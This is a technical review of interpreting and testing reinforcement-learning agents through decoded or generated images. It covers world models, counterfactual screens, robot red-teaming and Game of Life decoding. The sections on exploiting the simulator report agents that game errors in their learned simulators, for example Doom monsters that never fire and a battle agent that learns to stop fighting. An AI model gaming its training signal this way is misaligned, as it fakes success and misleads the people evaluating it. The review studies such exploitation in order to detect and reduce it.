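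The sliders show how each unit of z changes the picture, and the controller's weights could show how it affects the driving. Raising a unit by 1 changes the steering output, before squashing, by that unit's steering weight, whatever the frame. One could find the units with the largest steering weights and use the sliders to see what they change in the picture. *World Models* doesn't report this analysis, although its linear controller makes it unusually easy. However, changing z while holding h fixed can produce combinations that never occur in play.

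### Detailed walls and missing road tiles

Ha and Schmidhuber report that the Doom VAE reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, which doesn't affect the game. The racing VAE failed to reproduce tiles on the road, even though the agent earns its reward by driving over them. This can happen because the loss counts every pixel equally, so a large textured wall can contribute far more error than a small object that determines the game's outcome.

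Both agents still played well. The Doom VAE sometimes got the number of monsters wrong, but its agent survived in the real game. A mistake that looks serious in a decoded frame may therefore do little harm, perhaps because the agent can follow a road without telling its tiles apart. The controller may also give hardly any weight to the brick pattern, even though the pattern takes up room in the code.

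Ha and Schmidhuber suggest training the VAE together with a network that predicts rewards, so that the code captures more of what matters for the task, but the VAE might then need retraining for each new task. Another option is to weight the reconstruction error towards the parts of the screen that influence the agent's choices.

### Exploiting the simulator

In the Doom game, monsters across a room throw fireballs that the agent must dodge. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the game. For this experiment, the recurrent network also predicted whether the agent would die, which made it a complete simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside it.

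In early runs, the agent learned to move so that the simulated monsters never fired, or so that fireballs disappeared as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game. The simulator was only approximately right, and training rewarded any behaviour that exploited its errors. The controller also received the recurrent network's hidden state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

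To counter this, they made the simulator more random by raising its temperature τ. The usual scheme raises the probability of each Gaussian in the mixture to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the Gaussian in which a monster fires has a probability of 10% and the alternative has 90%. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance of firing falls to about 1.2%, at 0.1 it is below one in a billion, and at 1.15 it rises to about 13%. A higher temperature also widens each Gaussian, so fireballs move less predictably.

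Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

The agents trained at the two lowest temperatures were almost perfect in the simulator and slightly worse than random in the real game. At 0.10 the simulated monsters didn't fire no matter what the agent did, so it had nothing to learn from and wasn't really cheating. The agent trained at 1.15 got the best score in the real game, beating the leading published score of 820. At 1.30 the simulator was so difficult that the agent learned less, although its results also varied less.

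The simulator scores fall steadily down the table, with nothing to mark 1.15 as the best temperature, so choosing it required tests in the real game. The ± 556 is the spread over 100 games by one agent, so it doesn't measure how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

Training inside the simulator used only codes, not images. The decoder was there so that people could watch, and the vanishing fireballs were easy to notice on screen. But a single frame wouldn't have revealed the problem, because a room where nobody is shooting looks normal.

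### Exploitation in later agents

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a case where one way of behaving has a higher value than another in the learned model but a lower value in the real environment. It notes that this definition could apply wherever an imperfect model guides a search for good decisions.

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a problem that was harder to spot than the vanishing fireballs. An agent for a battle game with ten heroes was trained entirely in simulated episodes of 1,400 time steps. Its kills, deaths and wins in the real game all fell because it was learning to stop fighting, but no measurement inside the simulator tracked the change.

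The solution was to keep retraining the world model on the agent's newest real games, which corrected it in the situations the agent reached. Training also kept the agent close to the best version so far, judged by real games. The final agent won 70.2% of its real games on one of the two sides. Ha and Schmidhuber had proposed a similar loop of playing and retraining. The online version of *World Models* shows it on a pendulum that the agent has to swing upright. Random actions had rarely raised the pendulum, so the first simulator predicted raised positions badly. After 20 rounds, the data also covered the top half of the swing, and the simulator predicted more accurately.

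Exploitation isn't inevitable. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual rewards on one simulated balancing task and found only small differences, probably because the agent plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step, so errors have little time to build up.

### Dreamer: training the code and the prediction together

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn the code and the prediction at the same time. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, which they tested with the same settings on more than 150 tasks. Its world model has the loss

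loss = prediction + dynamics + 0.1 × representation

The prediction term covers the reconstructed frame, the reward and whether the episode continues. The other two terms both measure the KL divergence between the code's distribution given the frame and the distribution that the recurrent network predicted beforehand. The dynamics term improves the network's prediction, and the representation term pushes the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. Dreamer uses this prediction where a VAE uses a fixed prior, so a code adds little to the loss if it was predictable from the past. Both terms stop affecting training when the divergence is below 1 nat, which stops the encoder from making its codes predictable by removing information from them.

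Dreamer's decoder receives both h and z, the same inputs as the network that chooses actions. A decoded frame can therefore draw on the agent's memory, which wasn't possible with Ha and Schmidhuber's decoder. But the decoder is trained to reconstruct the current view. If the agent remembers a door behind it, that memory may be in h without the door appearing in the decoded frame.

In Dreamer, rewards also help to shape the code, as Ha and Schmidhuber had suggested. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction or the reward and value predictions from influencing the codes. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, the same kind of objective that led the earlier VAE to store brick patterns.

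Dreamer also gives its agent less opportunity to exploit the simulator. Its imagined sequences start from recorded experience and run for 16 steps, and the agent keeps collecting new experience during training. Ha and Schmidhuber's simulated Doom games could run for 2,100 steps, and their simulator was trained only on random play.

Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), returns to a separately trained autoencoder. With the autoencoder frozen, a relative of a diffusion model learns to predict its codes, using four denoising steps per frame. The agent learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practising in the real game, and found a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour tests.

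To check Dreamer 4's simulator, a person played inside it with a mouse and keyboard while the decoder drew the results. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier simulator tested. The pictures also revealed faults, including inventory items that were unclear or changed over time. Playing is a more demanding check than looking at frames, because the simulator has to respond correctly to whatever the player does. But a person attempting ordinary tasks is unlikely to find the odd simulator behaviour that an agent discovers over many rounds of training. Dreamer 4 makes such discoveries less likely by penalising its agent for moving too far from behaviour learned by imitating human players.

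### World models without a decoder

Several newer agents drop the decoder. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) argue in *R2-Dreamer* that reconstruction uses capacity on large backgrounds and can miss small objects that matter. Their agent keeps most of Dreamer's design but trains the state to match the image encoder's output, and adds a term that discourages different units from carrying the same information.

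The team tested R2-Dreamer on five tasks with shrunken objects, including one where an arm has to reach a target a third of its usual size. If that refers to its width, the target covers a ninth of its usual area and contributes roughly a ninth as much pixel error. R2-Dreamer did much better than Dreamer on these tasks and about as well on standard ones. It also trained 1.59 times faster than the team's own version of Dreamer.

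Reconstruction was important in Dreamer's own experiments, but those experiments removed it without replacing it with another visual objective. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) trained the model to predict its own internal representations instead of using reconstruction, and matched Dreamer on the survival game Crafter. Earlier agents without reconstruction had done worse on that game.

An agent like this produces no pictures, so researchers have to train a decoder afterwards to get them. Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, did so for NE-Dreamer, an agent that learns by predicting the encoder's output for the next frame. They froze the agent's states and trained a decoder to reconstruct the frames from them. In their examples, objects relevant to the task stayed visible over time, whereas in pictures made the same way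 from Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, they appeared and then faded, although the scene hadn't changed. NE-Dreamer also scored far higher on the four memory and navigation tasks tested.

A decoder trained afterwards can't influence what the agent stores. If a wall pattern shows up in its pictures, the agent didn't encode the pattern just to reduce the decoder's error. If an object is missing, the state may have lost it, or the new decoder may have left it out, since a small object adds as little to this decoder's error as it did to the original one's. A small classifier trained to detect the object from the state would help to show which happened. Bredis and colleagues show selected examples and don't count how often objects disappear.

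### From available information to the decision

A decoded frame is evidence of what an agent could use, but it doesn't show which parts influenced the action. If a fireball appears in the frame and the agent moves left, the agent may have been dodging the fireball or moving left anyway.

On the task with the small target, Morihira and colleagues covered one part of the image at a time and measured the effect on each agent's choice. R2-Dreamer's choices depended mainly on the area around the target, while the other agents responded to more scattered areas. The comparison used only the first frame of each episode, and the published maps cover two starting positions.

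This kind of test works well alongside a decoder. If the target appears in the decoded frame but covering it doesn't change the action, the agent probably has the information and isn't using it at that moment. If the target is missing from the decoded frame but covering it changes the action, the information reached the agent and the decoder failed to draw it.

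## Generated game states that expose an agent's weaknesses

Morihira and colleagues covered part of an existing frame to test how an agent uses it. One can also choose a behaviour first and search for pictures that cause it. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) did this for trained agents in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained a generative model on the screens an agent meets while playing, then searched the model's latent space for screens on which the agent behaves in a chosen way, such as expecting a low score whatever it does. Unlike the agent in *World Models*, these agents receive the original screen, not the generator's latent code.

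A search could also adjust the pixels directly, which works for some image classifiers. When Rupprecht and colleagues tried this on a game-playing agent, they got patterns that looked nothing like the game, even after adding blurring, random shifts and a penalty on noisy images. The agent responded strongly to these patterns but would never encounter them in play. Searching a latent space restricts the results to images that the decoder can produce.

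### Training the generator

The team recorded 10,000 frames while the agent played, with one action in ten chosen at random to add variety. The generator is a variant of the VAE with 100 latent units. The agent's own weights stay fixed. The loss has three terms:

loss = weighted reconstruction error + 0.001 × output disagreement + 0.0001 × KL

The KL term is the usual one for a VAE, and it lets a search start from a random code and still produce a sensible picture.

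The reconstruction term multiplies each pixel's squared error by that pixel's share of the total saliency, which measures how strongly the agent's output responds to a small change in the pixel. If the ball in Pong covers four pixels of an 84 by 84 screen, an ordinary VAE gives the ball 0.06% of the weight. If a quarter of the saliency falls on the ball, its weight becomes about 440 times as large. In the submarine game Seaquest, most of the weight fell on the player's submarine and nearby enemies. This weighting addresses the problem that Ha and Schmidhuber had with detailed walls and missing road tiles, and it doesn't need reward information.

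Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps have a mixed record as explanations. They use the maps only to decide where the reconstruction must be accurate, so a bad map doesn't directly mislead a reader. But if the map misses something the agent relies on, the generator may learn to leave it out.

To compute the output term, the team ran the agent on both the original frame and its reconstruction, then summed the squared differences between the outputs. Most of their Atari agents are deep Q-networks (DQNs), which output one Q-value per action. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes that action now, with later rewards counting for less. For these agents, the output term trains the decoder to produce frames that get Q-values similar to those of the originals. The decoder might do this partly by adding faint patterns that affect the agent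 but that people don't notice, as happened with the pixel art in *Pixel Auto-Encoder*.

### Playing on reconstructed frames

Rupprecht and colleagues ran a substitution test on the input instead of a hidden layer. They let the agent play while seeing only reconstructed frames, which they call giving it "generator goggles". The scores are averages over 20 runs:

| Frames the agent saw | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
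| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Rebuilt by a plain VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Rebuilt with saliency weighting only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Rebuilt with the full loss | 14 | 109 | 31 |

A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so with the plain VAE the agent went from winning comfortably to losing clearly. Saliency weighting recovered 12 of the 22 lost points, and the output term recovered the other 10.

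In Q*bert, the full loss helped only slightly, and the agent still scored less than half its score on real frames. The generator must be losing or distorting something this agent needs, so its Q*bert screens are less trustworthy than its Pong screens. The team produced pictures for about 50 Atari games but reported this test for only three of them.

A good score also applies only to reconstructions of frames recorded during play. The search goes on to codes that no recorded frame produced, and the agent may respond to flaws in the images generated from those codes, much as the Doom agent exploited errors in its simulator.

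### Searching for a screen

To find a screen, the team minimised

energy = target + α × KL

by gradient descent on the mean and standard deviation of the code. The target is a function of the agent's outputs on the decoded screen, so its gradient passes back through the agent and then through the decoder. The KL term holds the code near the prior, where the decoder has had practice.

One target is the value of the agent's best action. Because a plain maximum changes abruptly when another action becomes the best, the team used a smooth version:

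soft maximum = Σ q·exp(βq) / Σ exp(βq)

where q runs over the Q-values and β sets the sharpness. For two actions worth 1 and 3, this gives 2.76 at β = 1 and almost exactly 3 at β = 5. Minimising it produces screens on which even the best action looks bad to the agent. A soft minimum works the same way, and maximising it produces screens on which every action looks good. Maximising the gap between the two finds critical moments, when one action looks very good and another very bad. It is also possible to raise the value of a single action, such as moving left or braking.

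The pictures are usually easy to interpret. In Kung Fu Master, a critical screen showed a fighter with little health left and enemies on both sides. In Name This Game, where the player has to keep breathing under water, a critical screen showed the player close to the pipe that supplies air.

All these targets use the agent's own estimates, not the game's actual rewards. A screen from the "even the best action looks bad" search shows a state the agent rates as hopeless, whether or not it is. To find a weakness, a person has to know the game well enough to notice when the agent's estimates are wrong.

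### A submarine that ran out of air

In Seaquest, the player's submarine has limited oxygen and must surface to refill it. For each action, Rupprecht and colleagues searched for screens where the agent assigned that action a high value. Many of these screens showed a nearly empty oxygen meter. Going up is the only sensible action when oxygen is that low, but nearly empty meters also appeared on screens for every other action. The team concluded that the agent had not learned to surface for air. They then watched it play several games and found that it died mostly from suffocation, not collisions.

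The screens alone would not have been enough evidence. If the agent ignored the oxygen meter, the search would not favour a full one, and the level would depend on what the generator tended to draw. The team also trained generators for an agent that had learned Seaquest with a different algorithm, ACKTR. For that agent, low oxygen appeared on the screens where the choice of action mattered most, which suggests that it was aware of the danger. A nearly empty meter can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the target and on which actions it appears with.

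Rupprecht and colleagues concede that someone could have found the flaw in the 10,000 recorded frames, and argue that reviewing a handful of generated screens is much quicker. But the few games that confirmed the flaw would also have revealed it, without the need to train a generator. The method is more useful when the dangerous situation rarely comes up in ordinary play.

### Pedestrians missing from the dangerous screens

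The team trained an agent in their driving simulator among "reasonable pedestrians", who crossed at traffic lights or when no car was coming, because data collected on real roads would contain few people stepping in front of cars. They then generated 16 screens on which the agent expected a low return. These showed other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The team suspected that the agent did not recognise pedestrians as a danger, so they moved it to a simulation in which people crossed while looking at their phones, and the agent ran them over.

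This is the paper's best evidence, because the generated screens led to a prediction about a situation the agent had never met, and a test confirmed it. The reasoning behind the prediction is less secure. The generator presumably learned from scenes with the same careful pedestrians, so it may have been unable to draw an imminent collision even if the agent would have rated one as very bad. Sixteen screens are also a small sample for concluding that something is absent. The size of the weakness is unknown, since the team doesn't report how often the agent hit people or how an agent trained among careless pedestrians would have done.

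An earlier driving agent had a milder fault, unnecessary braking, which is a well-known problem in automated driving. Most of the screens that made it favour braking contained cars or people, but one of three random samples showed an empty road.

To check whether the generator was copying its training data, the team compared each sample with the closest training frame and counted a pixel as different if any colour channel had changed by more than 25%. In 73% of samples, over a fifth of the pixels differed, so most of the screens weren't direct copies. However, this measure can't show whether they are plausible new traffic scenes or poor reproductions of old ones.

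### The nearest screen that changes the action

A search for extreme values does little to explain why an agent acted as it did at a particular moment. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) start from a real frame and generate a similar one, called a counterfactual state, on which the agent would act differently. In an example from Q*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its cubes, the agent would have hopped in a different direction if it had already visited a certain cube.

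Their system splits the agent in two. The first part turns the last four frames into a hidden representation z of 256 numbers, and the second turns z into a probability for each action. Three more components produce the picture:

- An encoder compresses the current frame into 16 numbers. A discriminator tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to make it as uncertain as possible. The 16 numbers should then describe the parts of the scene that don't affect the choice of action.
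- A generator redraws the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. As the encoder has removed the information about the action, the generator has to take it from the probabilities.
- A Wasserstein autoencoder compresses z into 128 numbers, w, and rebuilds it. Like InfoVAE, it uses maximum mean discrepancy to shape its latent space.

To make the agent choose a new action, the system adjusts w by gradient descent to minimise

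‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − p)

where w₀ is the code for the real frame and p is the probability of the new action. The first part keeps the code close to the original, and the second falls as the new action becomes more likely. The system then decodes w into a new z, computes the action probabilities, and passes them to the generator along with the unchanged 16 numbers.

The Wasserstein autoencoder passes a substitution test on the hidden layer, because the agent's average score did not change when it chose its actions from the rebuilt hidden representation, z. But z affects the generated picture only through the action probabilities. In Space Invaders, which has six actions, the generator draws the whole screen from 22 numbers, six of which are these probabilities. The picture shows what usually accompanies those probabilities in a similar scene, and can miss most of what z contains.

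Small objects were hard to reconstruct here too, so Olson and colleagues ignored pixel errors of about two brightness levels or less out of 255. This stops thousands of nearly correct background pixels from outweighing a missing bullet. Unlike saliency weighting, it doesn't depend on the agent.

### Testing the pictures on people

Olson and colleagues recruited people who weren't experts in machine learning and had them play Space Invaders for five minutes. In the first study, 30 participants rated images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual states 4.00, and images from a simplified version of the generator 1.93. The difference of nearly one point between real and counterfactual frames was not statistically significant, but it is hard to dismiss on a six-point scale.

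In the second study, 60 people had to tell a normal agent from a flawed one. The flawed agent couldn't see its own ship, but it scored about as well as the normal one. Participants watched a video of each agent, said which they thought was malfunctioning and chose from four options what it couldn't see. They then studied 20 explanations, ten per agent, each showing the original frame, the changed frame and a version with the differences highlighted. After seeing a chart of their own judgements, they answered the same questions again.

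Half the participants saw counterfactual states, and the other half saw real frames. To find each real frame, the team searched 25 million recorded frames for those on which the agent had acted differently and chose the one with the closest z.

| | Generated screens | Nearest real frames |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found the flawed agent after the videos | 57% | 63% |
| Found it after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
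| Also named the flaw after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

Nobody in the group with generated screens had named the flaw from the videos alone. The drop from 63% to 47% in the group with real frames could be chance, but those frames clearly didn't help much. They were often so different from the original, with whole groups of aliens added or removed, that people couldn't tell which change mattered.

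The task suited the method, however. The ship never moved in the flawed agent's generated screens, so participants only had to notice one object that stayed still. The team had also considered agents blind to other things, but people could spot several of those flaws without help. They used a stronger setting of the adversarial term for the flawed agent to make its changes more visible, so the differences between the two sets of pictures did not come only from what each agent could see.

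### Screens the game can never produce

One objection to using generated screens is that they may show impossible game states. Olson and colleagues show a Seaquest screen with two player submarines, although the game has only one and no training frame contained two. The generator had conflicting information about the submarine's position and drew it in both places. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises a Ms Pac-Man example in which the changed screen supposedly makes the agent go left, although Ms Pac-Man is missing.

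Rupprecht and colleagues respond that their loss terms keep the generator close to real screens and make the agent react to generated screens as it would to real ones. This addresses the meaningless patterns that come from adjusting pixels directly, but it can't guarantee that the game could reach every generated screen. Olson and colleagues argue that perfect fidelity may not be necessary. Their comparison group saw only genuine frames and did worse, so a frame's closeness to the original seems to matter more to viewers than whether the game could produce it.

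That reply is fair for spotting a blind agent, but it leaves open whether the agent would act differently on the generated screen. Feeding the screen back to the agent tests this. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023), which Olson co-authored, ran this test and found that screens made by the earlier method triggered the intended action in only 17% to 28% of cases. Most of the explanations were therefore false, however realistic the screens looked. The earlier method's loss did not require the finished screen to produce the new action.

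Their own method treats the change as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. It groups frames by the action the agent chose, then trains a generative adversarial network to move a frame from one group to another. In such a network, a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The generated frames triggered the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases. Both methods generate a single frame, which the team repeated four times because the agents take a short sequence as input. An agent that relies on movement therefore received a frozen scene, which may explain some of the failures.

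In a harder task, Huber and colleagues asked participants to identify the object that mattered most to each of three Pacman agents, which had learned from different rewards. Participants scored one point per correct answer and averaged 0.8 points without counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson's and 1.65 with the new ones. Neither kind of counterfactual helped them choose the right agent for a given goal, and some participants complained about visual artefacts.

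A generated screen that could never occur in the game can still reveal something about how the network computes its choice, if the agent does respond to it as described. But it can't show that the agent will fail in the game. To show that, researchers have to reproduce the problem in the real environment, as Rupprecht and colleagues did with the submarine and the pedestrians.

Few researchers have continued in this direction. The 2025 survey counted only five methods that explain agents through counterfactual states, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that counterfactual explanations have so far appeared only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) varies the approach by running a world model backwards to generate an earlier state from which the agent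 would have done what the user wanted. In a user study, this helped people identify what in the environment had caused a failure.

### Successors that use diffusion models

Diffusion models reproduce small details better than the earlier generators did. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) argues that compact codes can drop details that matter in Atari games. Its agent, trained entirely inside a diffusion world model, averaged 1.46 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, a record for agents trained that way. *Look Back* (2026) uses a diffusion model of the dinosaur game in Google's Chrome browser to generate what would have followed a different action, with the game's random events unchanged. It uses the results to train agents, whereas Olson and colleagues change the screen to get a different action and use the results to explain agents.

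The work most similar to Rupprecht and colleagues' search now comes from safety testing. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a model that generates sensor errors likely to make a driving system crash. In its best scenario, 21.34% of the generated errors led to a collision. The study also measured how closely the generated failures resemble those found in large numbers of random simulations. The diffusion model scored 0.89 and an older search method scored 0.64. This comparison addresses the objection about impossible inputs more directly than checking that the inputs look realistic.

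In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion-based image editor to alter real frames from a robot's camera, for instance by adding a person or changing the lighting. A vision-language model picked the best of four edits, or discarded the frame if none followed the editing instruction. The team measured how far each edited frame's hidden representation in the robot's control network was from those of normal frames. They set a distance threshold that flagged normal frames at the same rate as the robot normally fails, and used the share of edited frames above it as the predicted failure rate.

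In more than 500 trials with real robots under 12 changed conditions, the predicted success rates were off by 0.1 on average for one control network and 0.19 for another. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would lower the success rate far more than having a person stand nearby. In the trials, the height change cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%. But the method only gives a failure rate from frames at the start of a task, and doesn't show what the robot would do wrong.

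In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used generated video to find unsafe behaviour that a real robot then repeated. They edited the opening frame and used Google's Veo, a diffusion video model fine-tuned on robot data, to generate what the robot's cameras would see as it acted. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop with scissors inside when told to close it. The team rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same. Across more than 1,600 real trials, the simulator also ranked different versions of the robot's software well, though it underestimated their success rates. It can still generate impossible images, such as an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper handles something else.

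Both robot projects start with changes that people or a language model have proposed, so they can miss a weakness nobody thought of. Rupprecht and colleagues' search doesn't need proposed changes, but it can find only situations that its generator has learned to generate.

Video generators can also mispredict failures while every frame looks plausible. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them against standard robot simulators and a real humanoid robot. In one simulated task, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a robot's success rate from 100% to 0%. Only two of the seven generators predicted any decline, and both predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of conditions, 95.2% of the predictions understated the change. The pairs were selected for having a large real change, so even a model with purely random errors would understate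 most of them. The generator that was best at comparing overall success rates had a correlation of 0.60 on that measure, but only 0.05 for the stage of the task at which different robot programs fail.

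## Decoding a network's intermediate steps in the Game of Life

Pictures decoded from a game-playing agent's activations are hard to check because nobody knows exactly what the activations represent. In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) used Conway's Game of Life, where the correct states can be calculated. They trained a network to predict a later state from the starting state, then used the network's own decoder to turn its intermediate activations into pictures. If the network works through the game step by step, the pictures should show the states in between.

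The Game of Life runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a cell with exactly three living neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with two keeps its state, and any other cell dies or stays dead. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) uses the game as a simple model of tasks with hidden steps, in which a network has to learn an update rule and apply it repeatedly.

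### A network that reuses one update

An encoder E turns the starting board into a hidden state, recurrent layers F update that state several times with the same weights, and a decoder D turns the last hidden state into a board. With three updates,

h₁ = F(E(s₁)),  h₂ = F(h₁),  h₃ = F(h₂),  prediction = D(h₃)

where s₁ is the starting board. Training compares the prediction with s₄, the board three steps later. The recurrent network in *World Models* learned to predict every next code, but this one gets no feedback on s₂ or s₃. After training, Wichers and colleagues computed D(h₁) and D(h₂) and compared them with the true intermediate boards.

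With the prediction loss alone, the decoder D learns to decode only h₃, so h₁ and h₂ could be in a format it can't decode. Training therefore averages the prediction loss with an autoencoder loss, the squared error between D(E(s₁)) and s₁. This pushes the encoder E to encode boards in a format that D can decode. F then has to start and end in that format, and a simple solution is to keep the format throughout and apply the game's rule once per update.

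### Scoring the decoded boards

To score a network, the team rounded every decoded cell to 0 or 1 and counted a decoded board as a match if at least 95% of its cells agreed with a true intermediate board. A match earned one point, or half a point if another decoded board had already matched the same true board. The score was the total points divided by the number of decoded boards or the number of true intermediate boards, whichever was smaller.

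With three game steps and three network updates, there are two intermediate boards, s₂ and s₃, and two decoded boards, D(h₁) and D(h₂). If D(h₂) matches s₃ and D(h₁) matches nothing, the score is 1/2 = 0.5. If both match s₃, the score is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and if they match different intermediate boards, it is 2/2 = 1. If the network makes three updates for two game steps, both decoded boards can match the only intermediate board, which gives 1.5/1 = 1.5.

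A 95% threshold would be too easy if the boards were nearly empty or hardly changed. If half the cells start alive at random, about 27% are alive after one step, so predicting that every cell is dead would be right for only 73% of them. But the team sometimes used the game's rules to produce more interesting starting patterns, which may change less from step to step. The team doesn't report a score for copying the starting board, which would show whether the threshold was too easy.

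### Which networks were readable

| Game steps and updates | Autoencoder loss | Shared weights | Networks | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 6 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 33 | 0.93 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 22 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 20 | 0.40 |

The table includes only networks that predicted the final board with at least 99% accuracy in training. A network can therefore solve the task even if its decoder often fails to decode its hidden states. For each network, the team took the better of two scores, with and without further adversarial training of the decoder, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

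Using one layer instead of three in the encoder and decoder raised the score by 0.14, and limiting the channels to 20 raised it by 0.09. With fewer layers, the hidden format probably has to stay closer to the board.

Wichers and colleagues also tracked when each decoded board became 98% accurate in 15 networks with three steps. On average, the second board reached that accuracy 5,533 training steps before the fourth, and the third reached it 2,773 training steps before the fourth. They think the network learns the intermediate boards first because it needs them to predict the last one. The same order would also be expected if the network were gradually improving a single shared update, since a mistake in one board spreads to neighbouring cells in the next.

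These results are still correlational. All the information about the start has to pass through h₁, but D might be decoding a part of h₁ that the later updates don't use. One could test this by changing a few cells of s₂, encoding the altered board, replacing h₁ with the result and running the remaining updates. If the final board changed as the game's rules predict, the network would be using what D shows. The paper doesn't include this test, though the autoencoder loss makes it easy because E can supply a hidden state for any board.

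*Visualizing neural network planning*, the team's forum post (Wichers, Tao and colleagues, 2024), describes a harder version in which the network outputs only the number of living cells. The decoder learned to reconstruct the starting board and never saw the correct final one. The decoded boards had an average correlation of 0.73 to 0.93 with the true ones, depending on the numbers of game steps and updates.

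### Training a network to be readable

The autoencoder loss changes the network under study. The 0.99 comes from networks that this loss made easier to read, so the 0.56 is a better guide for inspecting an existing network.

Even the 0.56 is ambiguous, because the missing boards could be absent from the hidden states or present in another format. Training a new decoder on the true intermediate boards would help, but a powerful decoder could compute the second board from a hidden state that holds only the first. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes comparing a decoder's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task that only the decoder could have learned. Here, the control could be boards generated by rules the network never encountered. If the decoder produced those equally well, its success on the real boards would show little about the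 network.

Changing a network is acceptable if the aim is to build one that people can monitor, but the choice of loss matters. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained language models to make their activations easier to decode. One loss pushed each activation towards its own reconstruction. This destroyed information, because an activation can become more like its reconstruction by losing whatever the reconstruction leaves out. Newly trained decoders couldn't recover the lost content, although the model's language performance was unchanged.

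The approach that worked added small linear decoders that had to predict facts from outside the network, such as which of 64 chosen words appeared in the text. In a small language model, Pythia-160M, new decoders could then detect these words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra training (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The extra training raised prediction loss by about 0.01 nats. Wichers and colleagues' autoencoder loss belongs with this approach because its target is the actual starting board, not a reconstructed activation.

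With 512 words, Dingeto's first version achieved a low training loss by always predicting that a word was absent, and a new decoder recovered nothing readable. So a decoder that helped with training shouldn't also be used to judge whether training worked. In the Game of Life experiment, D is used for both, although the comparison with true boards makes this less of a problem.

*SIM-CoT* (2025) describes a more direct approach for language models that reason in hidden states. During training, a decoder has to produce the text of each reasoning step from the corresponding hidden state, so finding those steps in the hidden states afterwards would be expected. The developers discard the decoder after training. Wichers and colleagues never used the intermediate boards in training, so finding them gives some evidence about what the network learned.

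### Boards that only look right

For the adversarial training, the team froze the encoder and recurrent layers and kept training the decoder. As in a generative adversarial network, the decoder learned to fool a discriminator, which was trained on real and decoded Game of Life boards. The decoder also still had to reconstruct the starting board and predict the final one.

| Setting | Score before | Score after |
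| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 game steps, 3 updates | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 3 game steps, 2 updates | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 3 of each, separate weights | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 3 of each, no autoencoder loss | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Training with the discriminator made the decoded boards match the true boards more accurately, even though the discriminator only checks whether a board looks like the Game of Life. The forum post reports that without this training, many decoded cells were somewhere between alive and dead, which may explain the improvement. If living cells come out at 0.4 and dead ones at 0.1, rounding makes them all dead. A decoder that learns to produce crisp boards may push the two groups apart and recover a difference that was already in the hidden state.

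Nobody could confirm such gains in a network whose intermediate states were unknown. Suppose a hidden state leaves a 30% chance that a certain cell is alive. An output of 0.3 gives the lowest average squared error, 0.21. A crisp board needs a 0 or a 1, and if the decoder makes such cells alive at random 30% of the time, the board looks more real but the average squared error doubles to 0.42. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) reports the same effect in networks that remove noise from images. Giving the adversarial loss more weight made the images harder to distinguish from real ones but raised their squared error.

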